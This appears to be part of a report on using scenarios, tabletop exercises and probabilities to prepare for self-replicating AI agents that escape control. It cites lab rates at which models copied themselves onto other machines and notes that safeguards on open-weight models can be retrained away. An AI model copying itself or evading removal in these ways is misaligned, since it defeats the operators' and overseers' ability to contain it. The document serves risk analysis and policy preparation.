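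Peter Schwartz, who worked on scenarios at Shell, describes a later example. In the 1980s the company's planners imagined that the Soviet Union might collapse, which would let more Russian energy into western Europe and push prices down. They did not think this especially likely, but Shell invested in cheaper extraction, which would keep its wells profitable if prices fell and save money if they didn't.

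### The steps, with an example

Planners differ over the details, but most follow roughly this sequence:

1. Choose the decision that the scenarios are meant to inform.
2. List the uncertainties that could affect it.
3. Select the few that would change the decision most.
4. Combine them into contrasting futures.
5. Test each option in every future.
6. Name early signs that would show which future is arriving.

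Suppose a national cybersecurity agency is budgeting next year's preparations for uncontrolled AI replication. Its list of uncertainties might include model size, the number of unprotected GPUs and the motives of whoever releases an agent. From the full list, it selects two: whether copies spread fast or slowly, and whether the response is coordinated or scattered. Combining them gives four futures.

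The earlier growth formula gives a number of copies for each of the four scenarios. Suppose that, without removals, a fast-growing population would double every three days and a slow-growing one every ten. In a coordinated response, internet providers remove copies at a rate of 0.18 a day, the rate from the Mirai clean-up with quarantine. In a scattered response, the rate is 0.10 a day, as in the clean-up without notification. The table shows the population after 30 days, starting from 1,000 copies. The doubling times and the effects of the measures are invented.

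| What the agency does | Fast, coordinated | Fast, scattered | Slow, coordinated | Slow, scattered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 4,600 | 51,000 | 36 | 400 |
| Sets up a centre that gets all providers to act together | 4,600 | 4,600 | 36 | 36 |
| Gets owners to fix flaws and replace default passwords, which halves the rate of copying | 140 | 1,600 | 13 | 140 |

Fixing flaws is the robust measure here because it reduces the number of copies in all four futures. It isn't enough in the worst future, where the population still grows, but adding the coordination centre would bring the number of copies there down to 140 too. The centre alone makes a large difference if the response would otherwise be scattered, but no difference if providers already cooperate.

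Other options fail the test more clearly. Shutting down large parts of the internet might be justified if copies were spreading fast and nobody was coordinating the response. In the slow futures, ordinary cleaning already shrinks the population of copies, so a shutdown would cut off hospitals and banks with little benefit. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) recommends that governments help protect model weights from theft. That could prevent a more dangerous outbreak, but it would not change any figure in this table if the copies ran an open-weight model.

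The ranking depends on the assumption that fixing flaws halves the rate of copying. If fixing flaws cut the rate by only a fifth, the fast, scattered future would end with about 12,700 copies, and the coordination centre would be the better choice there. The reduction could be this small if the agent found new flaws as owners fixed the old ones.

The agency could have learned that people should fix their computers without describing four futures, but the exercise also shows that, before paying for the centre, it should find out whether providers already work together. It can do this before any replicator appears by counting how many providers act on a warning about an ordinary botnet. The change in the number of copies during the first week of an outbreak would be another sign. The number would multiply by 2.5 in the fast, scattered future and by 1.4 in the fast, coordinated one, and it would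 fall in both slow ones.

The two uncertainties are also linked. A fast outbreak would be in the news within days and might push providers to cooperate, while a slow one might never get their attention. Giving all four futures equal space in a two-by-two table doesn't mean they are equally likely.

### Too many combinations

Planners can easily work through two uncertainties with two values each, which produce four combinations. Ten uncertainties with five values each produce 9,765,625. Convergence Analysis puts the practical limit for reasoning through every combination by hand at about four to six uncertainties.

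The simplest way to avoid analyzing too many combinations is to consider each uncertainty separately. Convergence Analysis gives the example of Hua and Belfield, who studied whether European competition law would remain enforceable as AI developed. Their five factors had 486 possible combinations, so they assessed the law against one factor at a time. This means they could miss effects that appear only when factors combine. For instance, most people who worry about AI would prefer slow progress, but fast progress might be better if making AI safe turns out to be easy, because its benefits would come sooner.

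Another approach is to rule out futures that contradict themselves. Most contradictions involve only two uncertainties, so planners can check pairs of uncertainties instead of reading all 9.8 million futures. Ten uncertainties form 45 pairs, each with 25 combinations of values, for a total of 1,125 combinations to check. Each impossible combination eliminates 390,625 futures.

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, worked roughly like this when it wrote scenarios for policymakers between August 2024 and April 2025. CFG began with 25 factors and kept nine. It dropped factors, such as a global recession, that mattered mainly through their effect on another factor, and factors, such as job losses, that mostly followed from others. It then gave each remaining factor only two values, yes or no, which left 512 (2⁹) combinations instead of the almost two million that five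 values each would have given.

CFG next discarded combinations that it judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. One rule excluded an arms race between the United States and China in a world where AI can't automate AI research. Another excluded worlds where one developer leads every rival by at least a year but the United States has a narrow lead over China, unless there was an international agreement. Those two rules alone reduce 512 combinations to 336. CFG grouped the remaining combinations into about ten storylines, which 20 outside experts criticised and helped to revise.

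The rules for excluding scenarios deserve as much scrutiny as the scenarios themselves. CFG ruled out an arms race without automated AI research, but one is possible, since two governments could each spend billions because they feared the other was about to succeed. CFG also left out futures in which powerful open-weight models are available and nobody misuses them on a large scale. It states that such futures are not unlikely, but it left them out because misuse is more relevant to policy. That is a sensible way to choose what to prepare for. However, it means that the scenarios can't be used as evidence of how often powerful open models would lead to disaster, because CFG removed the futures in which they are not misused on a large scale.

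Planners can also use software to narrow down the possible scenarios. Kilian and colleagues, whose work Convergence Analysis reviews, started with 14 factors and 15,116,544 combinations. They surveyed experts about each factor, and the software found four scenarios that captured the main clusters of answers. Four scenarios are manageable, but they can only be as good as the experts' forecasts, and scenario planning is meant to help when forecasts are unreliable. Clarke and colleagues instead drew a diagram of how 26 factors influence one another and the chance of a catastrophe. A planner can use the diagram to trace a policy's effects, but a missing or misplaced arrow would distort the result.

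### Scenario programmes for AI risk

Convergence Analysis started a research programme on AI scenarios in early 2024. Its *AI Clarity* divides the work into exploring how AI might develop and evaluating strategies across the resulting scenarios. It pairs threat models with "theories of victory", accounts of how humanity could avoid a catastrophe. It also acknowledges that detailed scenarios might do harm by revealing quicker routes to advanced AI or attracting investment in it.

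According to Convergence Analysis' *Convergence 2024 Impact Review*, the programme published ten articles and reports that year and set up a network of more than 30 scenario researchers. In October 2024 it helped bring 25 economists, AI policy experts and forecasters to Boston to examine the economic effects of three possible paths for AI up to 2030. Much of its output belongs to the exploratory first half of the programme. The clearest example of the second half is a December 2024 comparison of three global strategies: developing AI cooperatively, seeking a strategic advantage, and stopping development worldwide. It compared them under different assumptions about how soon very powerful AI arrives and how hard it is to make safe.

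CFG's *The future of AI* presents five scenarios, which differ mainly in whether AI progress is fast or gradual and whether one developer dominates. Each has two endings. In the scenario called Plateau, progress slows by late 2026 and small, cheap models spread widely. One ending is a period of modest, useful products. In the other, a research group strips the safeguards from a powerful open-weight model in December 2027, and criminals use it to automate their hacking. They take over thousands of American servers, and shutting those servers down causes billions of dollars in damage.

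The second ending is closer to a self-replication scenario, although people direct the attacks. Comparing the endings shows a policymaker that the same policy of openness could turn out well or badly, depending largely on how well safeguards and other defences hold. CFG therefore recommends pairing open models with stronger defences. Plateau opens with a slowdown in AI progress, which looks less plausible now that METR has found progress speeding up at Anthropic. The bad ending doesn't depend on a slowdown, though, because retraining can already remove an open-weight model's refusals.

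Canada's government has used scenarios in a similar way. On 26 March 2025, its Privy Council Office and the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, brought about 30 people to a workshop in Ottawa. They included security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and people from AI companies. Cass-Beggs and da Mota, in *AI National Security Scenarios*, report that the organisers chose three uncertainties: how quickly AI improves, how well people can control it, and how many developers are at the front. From these they built five scenarios for 2030:

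- AI stalls near its current level.
- AI becomes much more capable and mostly obeys its users, but society is vulnerable to misuse and over-reliance.
- Two or more competitors each control a superintelligent system.
- One actor controls the only such system.
- Nobody can control at least one such system.

The workshop's main conclusion was that governments should prepare for the full range of scenarios, including AI that matches or exceeds human abilities within five years. International cooperation looks robust because it is among the proposed responses to each of the last three scenarios, but this may depend on which scenarios the organisers chose. They picked scenarios that would illustrate neglected security risks, and three of the five include superintelligence. With a different selection, stronger cyber defences might have looked useful in nearly every scenario. The result is good evidence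 that cooperation would help if superintelligence arrived, but it provides no evidence that this will happen by 2030.

### Role-play and tabletop exercises

In a tabletop exercise, participants have to decide how to respond to a scenario, whereas readers can assume that governments would respond sensibly. Participants usually play ministers or company leaders, and a facilitator tells them what happens next. *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Avin, 2024) compares these exercises with other ways of imagining AI. Novels and films have to entertain, and they tend to give AI a body because robots are easier to picture than software. Experts writing alone know their own field but miss how it interacts with others. Avin concluded that there were too few realistic role-plays, and helped to create one called Intelligence Rising.

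#### Intelligence Rising

Players form four teams, two representing governments and two representing technology companies, all trying to develop extremely powerful AI. Each turn, every team chooses two policy actions and decides how to spend its research budget without knowing the other teams' choices. The facilitator then works out the results.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues reviewed 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. Most had 8 to 12 players, drawn from groups such as university courses, think tanks and AI companies. At least 39 included people working in or training for AI development or governance. Company teams often stressed safety when talking to governments but neglected it in private. Teams usually split into an American and a Chinese bloc, and the bloc that was losing the race often used military force to stop the other from deploying its AI. Theft of model weights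 or technical secrets was one of the most common events. Good outcomes almost always required rivals to cooperate.

These patterns are weaker evidence than 43 games might suggest. The three facilitators designed the game, decided the outcomes of players' actions and co-wrote the study. They also compared notes between games, and filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43. If they believed that AI races lead to war, they could have unintentionally steered game after game towards that ending. The players' choices are more informative than the consequences, because players chose freely. But most players came from circles already interested in AI risk, and real ministers might choose differently.

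#### Robot Insurgency

RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise is the most relevant to self-replication. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues ran four two-hour sessions in 2025, each with different participants, and reported them in *Infinite Potential* (2025). Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former US government officials, including former deputy secretaries, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The participants played the senior officials who advise the president on national security.

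In the first turn, a huge cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is behind it. In the second turn, set a week later, investigators have traced it to uncontrolled AI agents that are spreading through computer systems worldwide and taking over factories. The agents don't communicate, and their motives are unknown.

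Participants found that their response depended almost entirely on who was responsible for the attack. If China had launched it, they wanted to prepare for a military confrontation. If the agents were acting on their own, they wanted China's help in locking down networks. They could not do both, so they asked for a much faster way to trace attacks by AI. They also looked for "no-regret" options, which would make sense whoever was responsible. These included strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. Strengthening infrastructure is close to the robust measure in the two-by-two example, although the participants reached it by varying the attacker instead of the speed of spread.

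They also found gaps. Nobody had a good list of which systems to disconnect first, or knew whether the government could shut down selected privately owned machines. In one session, participants pointed out that the agents would probably have compromised ordinary telephone and internet links, so officials would need another way to talk. Two groups could not agree on what the public should do. Some wanted civilians to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that civilians would wreck equipment needed for the recovery.

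The exercise provides no evidence that such an outbreak could happen. It assumes the earlier steps of the self-replication scenario and begins at steps 5 and 6, when the copies are already numerous and doing harm. The robots and factories also go far beyond anything in the replication experiments, and may reflect the preference for embodied AI that Avin noticed in fiction. The exercise's findings are about the government's readiness, and several would matter just as much in a cyberattack by people.

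#### Exercises in Europe

Shamir, van Soest and colleagues used the same two-turn method in Germany, the Netherlands and France (*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, 2026). In each session, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were carrying out large numbers of cyberattacks with FlowGPT, a fictional model whose developer the government had publicly supported. In the second turn, another developer released an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards, so putting pressure on FlowGPT's developer no longer solved the problem.

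The officials spent time arguing over whether they faced a national crisis or a routine problem, because nobody had agreed on a threshold in advance. They recommended setting such thresholds beforehand. They also had no independent way to assess FlowGPT and had to rely on what its developer told them. They thought specific advice to the organisations most at risk would be more useful than a general warning or silence.

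American and European officials faced different scenarios, but both groups had difficulty working out what was happening before they could respond. The finding is more convincing than it would be from either exercise alone, although RAND researchers helped design both and used the same format.

### Whether scenario planning improves judgement

Shell's success in 1973 is weak evidence that scenario planning works, though it is the evidence people usually cite. The company may have coped better because it had good managers, who may also be more willing to try new methods. Linneman and Klein found in a 1981 survey that companies were more likely to use scenarios if they were large, planned far ahead or were in capital-intensive industries. Comparing companies that use scenarios with those that don't would therefore partly measure these differences. People also retell Shell's successes more often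 than the cases in which scenarios made no difference.

There are few controlled studies of scenario planning. The experts in Tetlock's test, described earlier, made worse forecasts after working through scenarios, which is a good reason not to use scenario exercises to estimate probabilities. But the test did not measure whether the exercises help people choose better plans. Someone could overestimate the chance of a hospital cyberattack and still be right to keep offline backups.

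The AI programmes have not shown that their scenarios improve decisions. Convergence Analysis's review of its 2024 work lists publications, consultations and rules that its advice influenced, but doesn't compare the resulting decisions with what officials would otherwise have done. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that running the games greatly increased their concern about a war over AI. They may have learned something about how races unfold, but repeatedly imagining such a war could have raised their concern even if the games were misleading.

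A fair trial of scenario planning would randomly assign some teams to plan with scenarios and others to spend the same time on ordinary analysis. All the teams would then face a crisis none had rehearsed, and judges who didn't know how each team had prepared would score their decisions. RAND has proposed a less rigorous but still useful test, which would repeat the Robot Insurgency exercise and give participants some of the abilities earlier groups asked for, such as a quick way to trace an attack. If participants still struggled, tracing attacks might matter less than the earlier groups believed.

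Scenarios have a better record of exposing gaps, perhaps because people can check a gap directly. In 2001, an American exercise called Dark Winter simulated a smallpox attack and showed that hospitals lacked the capacity for a sudden wave of patients. Hospitals can count their spare beds without knowing how likely such an attack is. In Robot Insurgency, a list of systems to disconnect is missing, and an official can likewise check whether a real one exists.

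Arie de Geus, who led planning at Shell, concluded that most of the benefit of scenario planning came from the decisions people made after writing the scenarios. If so, a workshop that produces a vivid report but changes no plans misses most of that benefit.

### The Brookings criticism

The best-developed criticism of scenarios in AI policy comes from *The Rise of the Futurists*, a Brookings Institution paper by Montgomery and Nelson (2020). They argue that planners tend to anchor on a scenario, treating it as the starting point for all later estimates and adjusting too little. Offering several scenarios doesn't reliably prevent this, because people may fix on one and neglect the rest. Frightening scenarios make the anchoring worse, because fear leads people to ignore how unlikely an event is.

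Their most telling example comes from RAND, where scenario planning began. In 1960, 90 per cent of its nuclear war scenarios started with a surprise attack on the United States, although such an attack was very unlikely. Preparing for one encouraged the government to keep its missiles ready to launch at short notice, which increased the danger of an accidental war. The scenarios may therefore have increased the risk of a more likely disaster than the one they described.

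Montgomery and Nelson also warn that imagined futures can displace real knowledge. President Clinton increased spending on defence against biological weapons after reading *The Cobra Event*, a novel whose premise was biologically implausible. A think tank's scenario could have the same effect on a minister who remembers the story but forgets that it was invented.

Planners reply that scenarios were never meant to be evidence about what will happen. Cass-Beggs and da Mota ask readers to set likelihood aside for a while and consider "What if they occurred?" CFG chose not to give probabilities because it wanted policymakers to think through each future and the decisions leading to it. Montgomery and Nelson accept part of this. They agree that examining scenarios deliberately is better than letting familiar stories shape a plan unnoticed, and that officials who rely only on probabilities can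 round a small risk down to zero, as they did before September 2001 with the use of aircraft as weapons.

The planners answer a criticism of how people actually use scenarios by describing how people should use them. A disclaimer at the front of a report won't stop a minister from anchoring on its most frightening chapter. Looking for robust measures, which help in all four futures, is a better defence, because they are still good choices if the minister can think about only one future.

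That defence has a limit, because planners can also anchor on the whole set of scenarios. All four futures in the replication example assume that AI agents are already loose. Montgomery and Nelson recommend including more commonplace scenarios, and the obvious one to add here is a fifth future in which no agent ever replicates and criminals carry on as before. In that future, fixing flaws would still help, because criminals exploit the same ones. A coordination centre would be useful only if it also handled ordinary botnets, so the agency should design it to do that from the start.

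Their advice on realism is harder to follow. They want scenarios to depart from the present as little as possible, which includes not relying on machine-learning methods that don't yet exist. In 2021, that rule would have counted against one of Kokotajlo's best forecasts, that language models would turn into capable agents. The rule helps planners avoid far-fetched scenarios, but in a field that changes this quickly it would also exclude some of the futures they most need to consider.

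## Whether to attach probabilities to scenarios

The Centre for Future Generations published its AI scenarios without probabilities, and the organisers of Canada's workshop asked readers to set likelihood aside. Climate researchers have argued for 25 years about whether to attach probabilities to scenarios. When probabilities are missing, readers can supply their own, as they did with one climate scenario.

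### The dispute over climate scenarios

In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, published 40 scenarios of greenhouse gas emissions up to 2100. The team that wrote them held that nobody could say how likely any of them was. Schneider (2001), in *What is 'dangerous' climate change?*, objected that a sensible response to global warming depends on how likely each scenario is. He argued that if the experts who understand the scenarios don't estimate the probabilities, people who know less will guess them.

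Grubler and Nakicenovic (2001), who had helped write the scenarios, replied two months later in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate*. They wanted researchers to study all the possible outcomes instead of guessing which was most likely. They considered probabilities for emissions spurious, because emissions depend on what people choose to do. Physicists can use past measurements to estimate how much a given amount of carbon dioxide will warm the planet, but no measurement can show which energy policies China will adopt in 2060.

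Pollsters are often right about how people will vote, and they can learn from their mistakes because elections happen regularly. The world will replace fossil fuels only once, so climate forecasters don't have the same chance to learn. Climate forecasts are also meant to influence the choices they describe. If governments cut emissions in response to a forecast of high emissions, the forecast will turn out wrong. A conditional forecast, such as one that assumes current policies continue, avoids this problem.

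Nakicenovic and three colleagues later set out the case more fully in *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers* (Lempert et al., 2004). They describe climate policy as involving "deep uncertainty", meaning that people don't know or can't agree on how the system works, how likely its inputs are or how to value the results. Lempert and colleagues accept probabilities for the climate's response to emissions, but worry that politicians will believe whichever expert estimates suit their values. Supporters of probabilities worry that politicians without expert estimates will invent convenient ones. The two sides therefore disagree about whether expert estimates would restrain politicians.

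### How a worst case became "business as usual"

Schneider's warning came true with RCP8.5, an emissions pathway published in 2011 in which carbon dioxide emissions triple by 2100 and coal use increases fivefold. Hausfather, Peters and Forster explain in *On the death of RCP8.5* that researchers chose it as a worst case, at around the 90th percentile of the available scenarios without new climate policy. Many people then presented it as "business as usual", the most likely result of doing nothing. Hausfather and his co-authors blame this partly on poor communication between the energy modellers who wrote the scenarios and the climate scientists who used them.

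Hausfather and Peters (2020), in *Emissions*, urged researchers to stop treating the worst-case pathway, RCP8.5, as the most likely one. *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions* (2020) defended the pathway because its total emissions were within 1 per cent of the historical total and it best matched the emissions expected up to mid-century under current and stated policies. This is weak evidence about the later decades, when the pathway's coal use becomes extreme. On the same measure, two moderate pathways from the next generation of scenarios fit near-term emissions much better than SSP5-8.5, the successor to RCP8.5.

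The newest climate scenarios leave out emissions as high as those in SSP5-8.5. Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, call such emissions implausible, citing the falling cost of renewable energy, the growth of climate policy and recent emission trends. Hausfather (2026), in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, reports that the highest new scenario leads to about 3.3°C of warming by 2100, compared with 4.7°C for SSP5-8.5 in the same simple climate model.

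Misreading RCP8.5 also distorts estimates of how much progress the world has made. RCP8.5 leads to about 1.7°C more warming than the new scenario based on current policies. Anyone who thought the world had been heading for RCP8.5 would credit policy and technology with the whole difference. Hausfather and colleagues credit them with about 0.7°C, because RCP8.5 was never likely.

Van Vuuren and colleagues still give no probabilities, since calculating them would require judgements on which researchers disagree. They do expect the highest and lowest scenarios to be less likely than those in between. They also warn against treating the middle scenario, which keeps policies as they were in 2025, as the most likely.

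A loose ranking may be less misleading than a percentile. RCP8.5 was at the 90th percentile of published scenarios, but this did not mean there was a 10 per cent chance that emissions would be at least that high. If modellers had published more scenarios that relied on coal, RCP8.5's percentile would have fallen, even though the likelihood of such high emissions would have been the same.

Researchers can calculate probabilities for emissions if they make assumptions. *Probabilistic Projections of Baseline 21st Century CO2 Emissions* (2019) used historical economic trends and found that total emissions exceeded those of SSP5-8.5 in only a small fraction of simulations. It recommended more moderate baselines, years before the official scenarios dropped SSP5-8.5. But its probabilities depend on the assumptions that fossil fuel resources have a fixed limit and that efforts to cut emissions don't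 change greatly.

On balance, the history of RCP8.5 supports Schneider's view of how people use scenarios, but it doesn't refute Grubler and Nakicenovic's point about social choices. In practice, climate researchers attach probabilities to the physical response and not to those choices. Hausfather, for example, gives a 90 per cent range of 2.2 to 3.9°C for the warming that the current-policy scenario would cause, but no probability that the world will follow it. The same division makes sense for self-replication. Experiments can measure how often an agent installs a copy, but whether a clean-up succeeds depends on what companies and governments decide. People could easily mistake Palisade's simulated 13,000 copies in 12 hours for a likely outcome, as they did with RCP8.5, if the figure is repeated without adding that it is an upper bound.

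### Dark speculation

Insurers sometimes have to assess disasters that have never happened. In one US government exercise, they estimated their losses if a car bomb spread radioactive material across part of Atlanta. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, propose a similar process for AI, with these steps:

1. An agency writes a detailed story of a catastrophe, ideally including a point at which a different decision would have prevented it.
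2. Insurance underwriters, working separately, estimate how often such an event would happen and how much it would cost.
3. Meanwhile, the underwriters update their estimates for disasters that have actually occurred.
4. The agency combines the imagined and observed risks, and publishes the story and the estimates for decision-makers to use.
5. The agency writes another story and the process repeats.

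The underlying model is a standard one in insurance. If events of type k happen λₖ times a year on average and cost ξₖ each, the expected loss per year is

λ₁ξ₁ + λ₂ξ₂ + … + λₙξₙ.

Suppose underwriters expect self-copying agents to shut down a hospital group once in 50 years, at a cost of $500 million. The expected loss is 0.02 × $500 million, or $10 million a year. Most years would have no loss, but the chance of at least one shutdown in a decade would be 1 − e^(−0.2), or 18 per cent.

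An analyst who studies only past disasters will miss part of this risk. If the analyst notices a share π of it, the estimate of the expected annual loss will be too low by (1 − π)λξ. For example, if the true expected loss λξ is $10 million a year and π is 30 per cent, the analyst will estimate $3 million, which is $7 million too low.

However, this formula measures the analyst's error against the underwriters' estimate, so it can't show that the underwriters are right. If the true rate were once in 500 years, the expected loss would be $1 million a year, and the analyst's $3 million would be closer than the underwriters' $10 million. Carpenter and colleagues allow for errors in the estimated losses but assume that these errors average to zero. They acknowledge that nobody can check an estimate against a catastrophe that hasn't happened.

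The Atlanta exercise is a good precedent for estimating losses, since insurers know which buildings and workers they cover. The government did not ask for estimates of frequency, so the exercise is a poor precedent for those.

Underwriters also need to know how broad a class of events each story represents. The Atlanta story specifies a street corner and a time of day, but a useful frequency would cover similar attacks on any American city. If one story represents "criminals release an agent that shuts down a hospital" and another represents "an agent shuts down a hospital", adding their expected losses counts some events twice.

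#### Why the writers don't set the probabilities

Carpenter and colleagues keep the writers and underwriters apart so that the underwriters can judge each story sceptically and, if necessary, give it a frequency close to zero. Koehler's work on explanation and confidence supports this separation, since it suggests that writers become overconfident in their own stories.

Separating underwriters from scenario writers doesn't stop a detailed story from influencing the underwriters' estimates. The forecasters in Istanbul had not written the story about Poland, but they still gave the more detailed version a higher probability. A simple safeguard would be to tell some underwriters only the outcome and compare their estimates with those of colleagues who read the whole story. Carpenter and colleagues also recognise that if underwriters are as anxious as the writers, the underwriters' estimates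 could lead a regulator to ban a technology without good reason.

The simplest version of the model assumes that one catastrophe doesn't change the chance of another. The paper acknowledges that real attacks often come in clusters. Replication outbreaks probably would too, because criminals would imitate a successful one until owners fixed the flaws it had used. Underwriters could therefore estimate the average rate over a decade correctly and still badly misjudge the risk in the month after the first outbreak.

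### Asking experts about each step

Other researchers divide a scenario into steps and ask experts about each. The nonprofit SaferAI did this in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), which contains nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks. The models estimate how AI changes the number of attackers, the frequency of their attacks, their chance of success and the resulting harm. Human experts, and AI models imitating experts, estimated how these quantities depend on an AI system's scores in hacking tests. A simulation then combined the estimates, including the uncertainty in each.

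Estimating the probability of each step separately makes it easier to see where two people disagree, and a new test score changes only the estimates that depend on it. Each estimate must still be conditional on the earlier steps having happened. Dark speculation is better suited to finding dangers that are not yet in any model, but an underwriter's single figure for a whole story shows much less of the reasoning behind it.

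*Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), from the Forecasting Research Institute, shows why conditional estimates are useful. It surveyed 46 experts and 22 superforecasters about the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the risk at 0.3 per cent a year, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving. Most experts did not expect AI to do so before 2030, but later tests suggested that it already had. Readers could still use the conditional estimate of 1.5 per cent despite this error about the date, though the test results don't show whether that estimate was accurate.

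A similar survey on replication could ask experts how likely a growing population of copies would be if an open-weight model could break into ordinary company servers. Their answers would be useful even if the experts misjudged when such a model would appear.

### A 70 per cent forecast, and what it leaves out

In early 2025, one forecaster gave a 70 per cent chance that self-replicating AI would be spreading across the cloud before 2030, but declined to treat estimates of the consequences the same way. The copies might hardly affect the world, because they would struggle to obtain resources and try to avoid attention. Or there might be millions of them, causing trillions of dollars in damage.

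The forecaster's reason was that the 70 per cent mostly reflected chance, while any figure for the consequences would mostly reflect ignorance. Chance here means uncertainty that remains even when the odds are known, as with the next roll of a fair die, and ignorance means a lack of knowledge that somebody could obtain. For example, Qwen3.6-27B copied itself in 16 of 48 runs in Palisade's experiment. Further runs would give a more precise success rate, but even someone who knew that the rate was exactly 33 per cent could not tell whether the next run would succeed. Not knowing how many poorly secured GPU servers are reachable from the internet is a case of ignorance, because a survey could largely answer that.

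The same percentage can express independent chance or doubt about whether an event is possible at all, and the difference matters when the event can happen repeatedly. Suppose each released agent has a 10 per cent chance of starting a growing population. If the releases succeed or fail independently, ten of them have a 65 per cent chance of producing at least one such population. But if 10 per cent is the probability that any population could grow at all, and every release would succeed if one could, ten releases still have only a 10 per cent chance.

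The forecaster's division is too neat, because the 70 per cent also reflects a lot of ignorance. In early 2025 nobody knew how soon models would be able to break into a server and install themselves there, or how many people would want to release them. The forecast is also hard to score, because it doesn't specify how many copies count as spreading or how long they must survive.

Time has also passed without a confirmed case. If the risk were the same every year, a 70 per cent chance over five years would fall to about 51 per cent after two years without one. But the risk has probably risen, because models can now do things in laboratories that they could not do in early 2025. So the forecaster could reasonably still say 70 per cent, but would need to give different reasons.

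Published probabilities for the same event are scarce. Among the closest sources, Zhou and Freeman forecast benchmark scores, Amodei gave no probability with his warning about the internet, and the *Rogue Replication Timeline* is a scenario. Averaging these with the 70 per cent would make no sense, because they aren't estimates of the same event's probability.

### Whether the numbers are too unreliable to use

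The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject probabilities for the most extreme outcomes. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they consider three ways to justify a probability. The first is to count past cases, as insurers do with car accidents, but there are no past cases of AI destroying humanity. The second is to calculate from well-tested theory, as astronomers do with asteroid impacts, but there is no such theory for AI. The third is personal judgement, which they regard as guesswork that looks more exact than it is.

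They add that a good record on ordinary questions doesn't show that a forecaster can estimate very small risks. Showing that an estimate of 1 per cent per case was too high, at the usual standard of statistical evidence, would require about 300 comparable cases without a catastrophe. The forecasts also vary widely. In a 2022 tournament, the median expert gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 per cent.

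The usual reply is that governments rely on probabilities even when they don't state them. Suppose a disaster would cost $1 billion, and a $10 million programme would be certain to prevent it. A government that rejects the programme purely on cost is acting as if the chance of the disaster is below 1 per cent. Stating the figure would at least let other people challenge it.

The reply is correct, but it doesn't make anybody's estimate reliable. The government's decision shows only that its implied probability is below 1 per cent, and even that depends on the cost estimates. The government might have rejected the programme because it doubted that the programme would work. The 1 per cent is still useful as a threshold, since officials may be able to agree that a risk is clearly above or below it without agreeing on the exact size of the risk. Lempert and colleagues recommend a similar approach,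 in which analysts work out how likely the worst outcomes would have to be before a different policy became the better choice. Smith and Stern (2011) argue that governments can act rationally on climate change even without the probabilities that a standard calculation of expected benefit requires.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strong against giving a precise probability of extinction from self-replicating AI, but much weaker against giving probabilities for the earlier steps of the scenario, where researchers can count successes and failures.

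### Which steps can bear a number

As of December 2026, the evidence supports some kind of number for every step of the scenario, but that number is seldom the probability a reader would want.

| Step | What the evidence supports | What nobody has measured |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A model runs unsupervised | A probability close to 100 per cent, since anyone can run an open-weight model | How many unsupervised agents there are |
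| 2. It gains access to another machine | Control in 36 per cent of attempts on the Toronto test network | The rate against defended machines |
| 3. It installs a working copy | Success in 33 per cent of Qwen3.6-27B's runs, excluding refusals | How often an agent would find a suitable GPU server |
| 4. The copies do the same | Success in 9 per cent of runs for Qwen3.5-122B-A10B's first copies and 6 per cent for the next | How long a chain would last outside a laboratory |
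| 5. Copies appear faster than people remove them | A threshold: to outgrow a clean-up like Mirai's with quarantine, they must double in under 3.8 days | How fast they would double, and how well providers would respond |
| 6. The copies do serious harm | The cost of past malware, such as about $10 billion for NotPetya | How likely copies are to cause harm on any given scale |

For steps 1 to 4, a forecaster can defend a rough probability of a clearly defined event, such as an agent making three successive working copies before 2028 on real machines without the owners' permission. The forecaster can't simply multiply the laboratory rates to get this probability, because real agents would face harder targets but could try many times. The forecaster should give a wide range and explain how it accounts for both differences.

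At present, only conditional estimates are possible for step 5. For example, the growth formula implies that the population will shrink if copies double every five days and providers quarantine infected customers as they did for Mirai, but any estimate of the chance that both conditions will hold is close to a guess. For step 6, one could reasonably estimate the chance of a week's disruption to hospitals given a large population of copies, at least to within a factor of ten, but there is no similar basis for estimating the chance of human extinction.

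Better evidence would help most with step 5. A survey of exposed GPU servers would show how many machines the copies could use, and a drill with a harmless imitation of an outbreak would show how quickly providers act.

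## What weight a scenario should carry in a decision

The more people would lose by acting on a scenario that turned out to be wrong, the more support it needs. For example, a scenario in which copies of an AI keep hijacked GPUs for months is a good reason to count exposed GPU servers but a poor reason to ban open-weight models.

| Use | Example | Support the scenario needs |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting research | Surveying how many GPU servers an agent could reach | Nobody has ruled it out, and the answer would affect a decision |
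| Designing a test | Checking whether an agent can copy itself onto a monitored server | A mechanism specific enough to try |
| Rehearsing a response | A hospital practises working for a week without computers | Plausible damage, whatever causes it |
| Justifying a cheap precaution | Funding a centre that coordinates internet providers | A probability above a low threshold, or benefits that don't depend on the scenario |
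| Justifying a costly restriction | Banning the release of powerful open-weight models | A probability above a high threshold, and evidence that the ban would work and that nothing cheaper would |

The self-replication scenario already has enough support for research, tests and rehearsals. For precautions and restrictions, the answer depends on where the threshold lies.

### The break-even rule

Suppose a measure costs C and would prevent a share s of a loss L. If the loss has probability p, the measure prevents an expected loss of p × L × s. It is worth its cost if

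p > C / (L × s).

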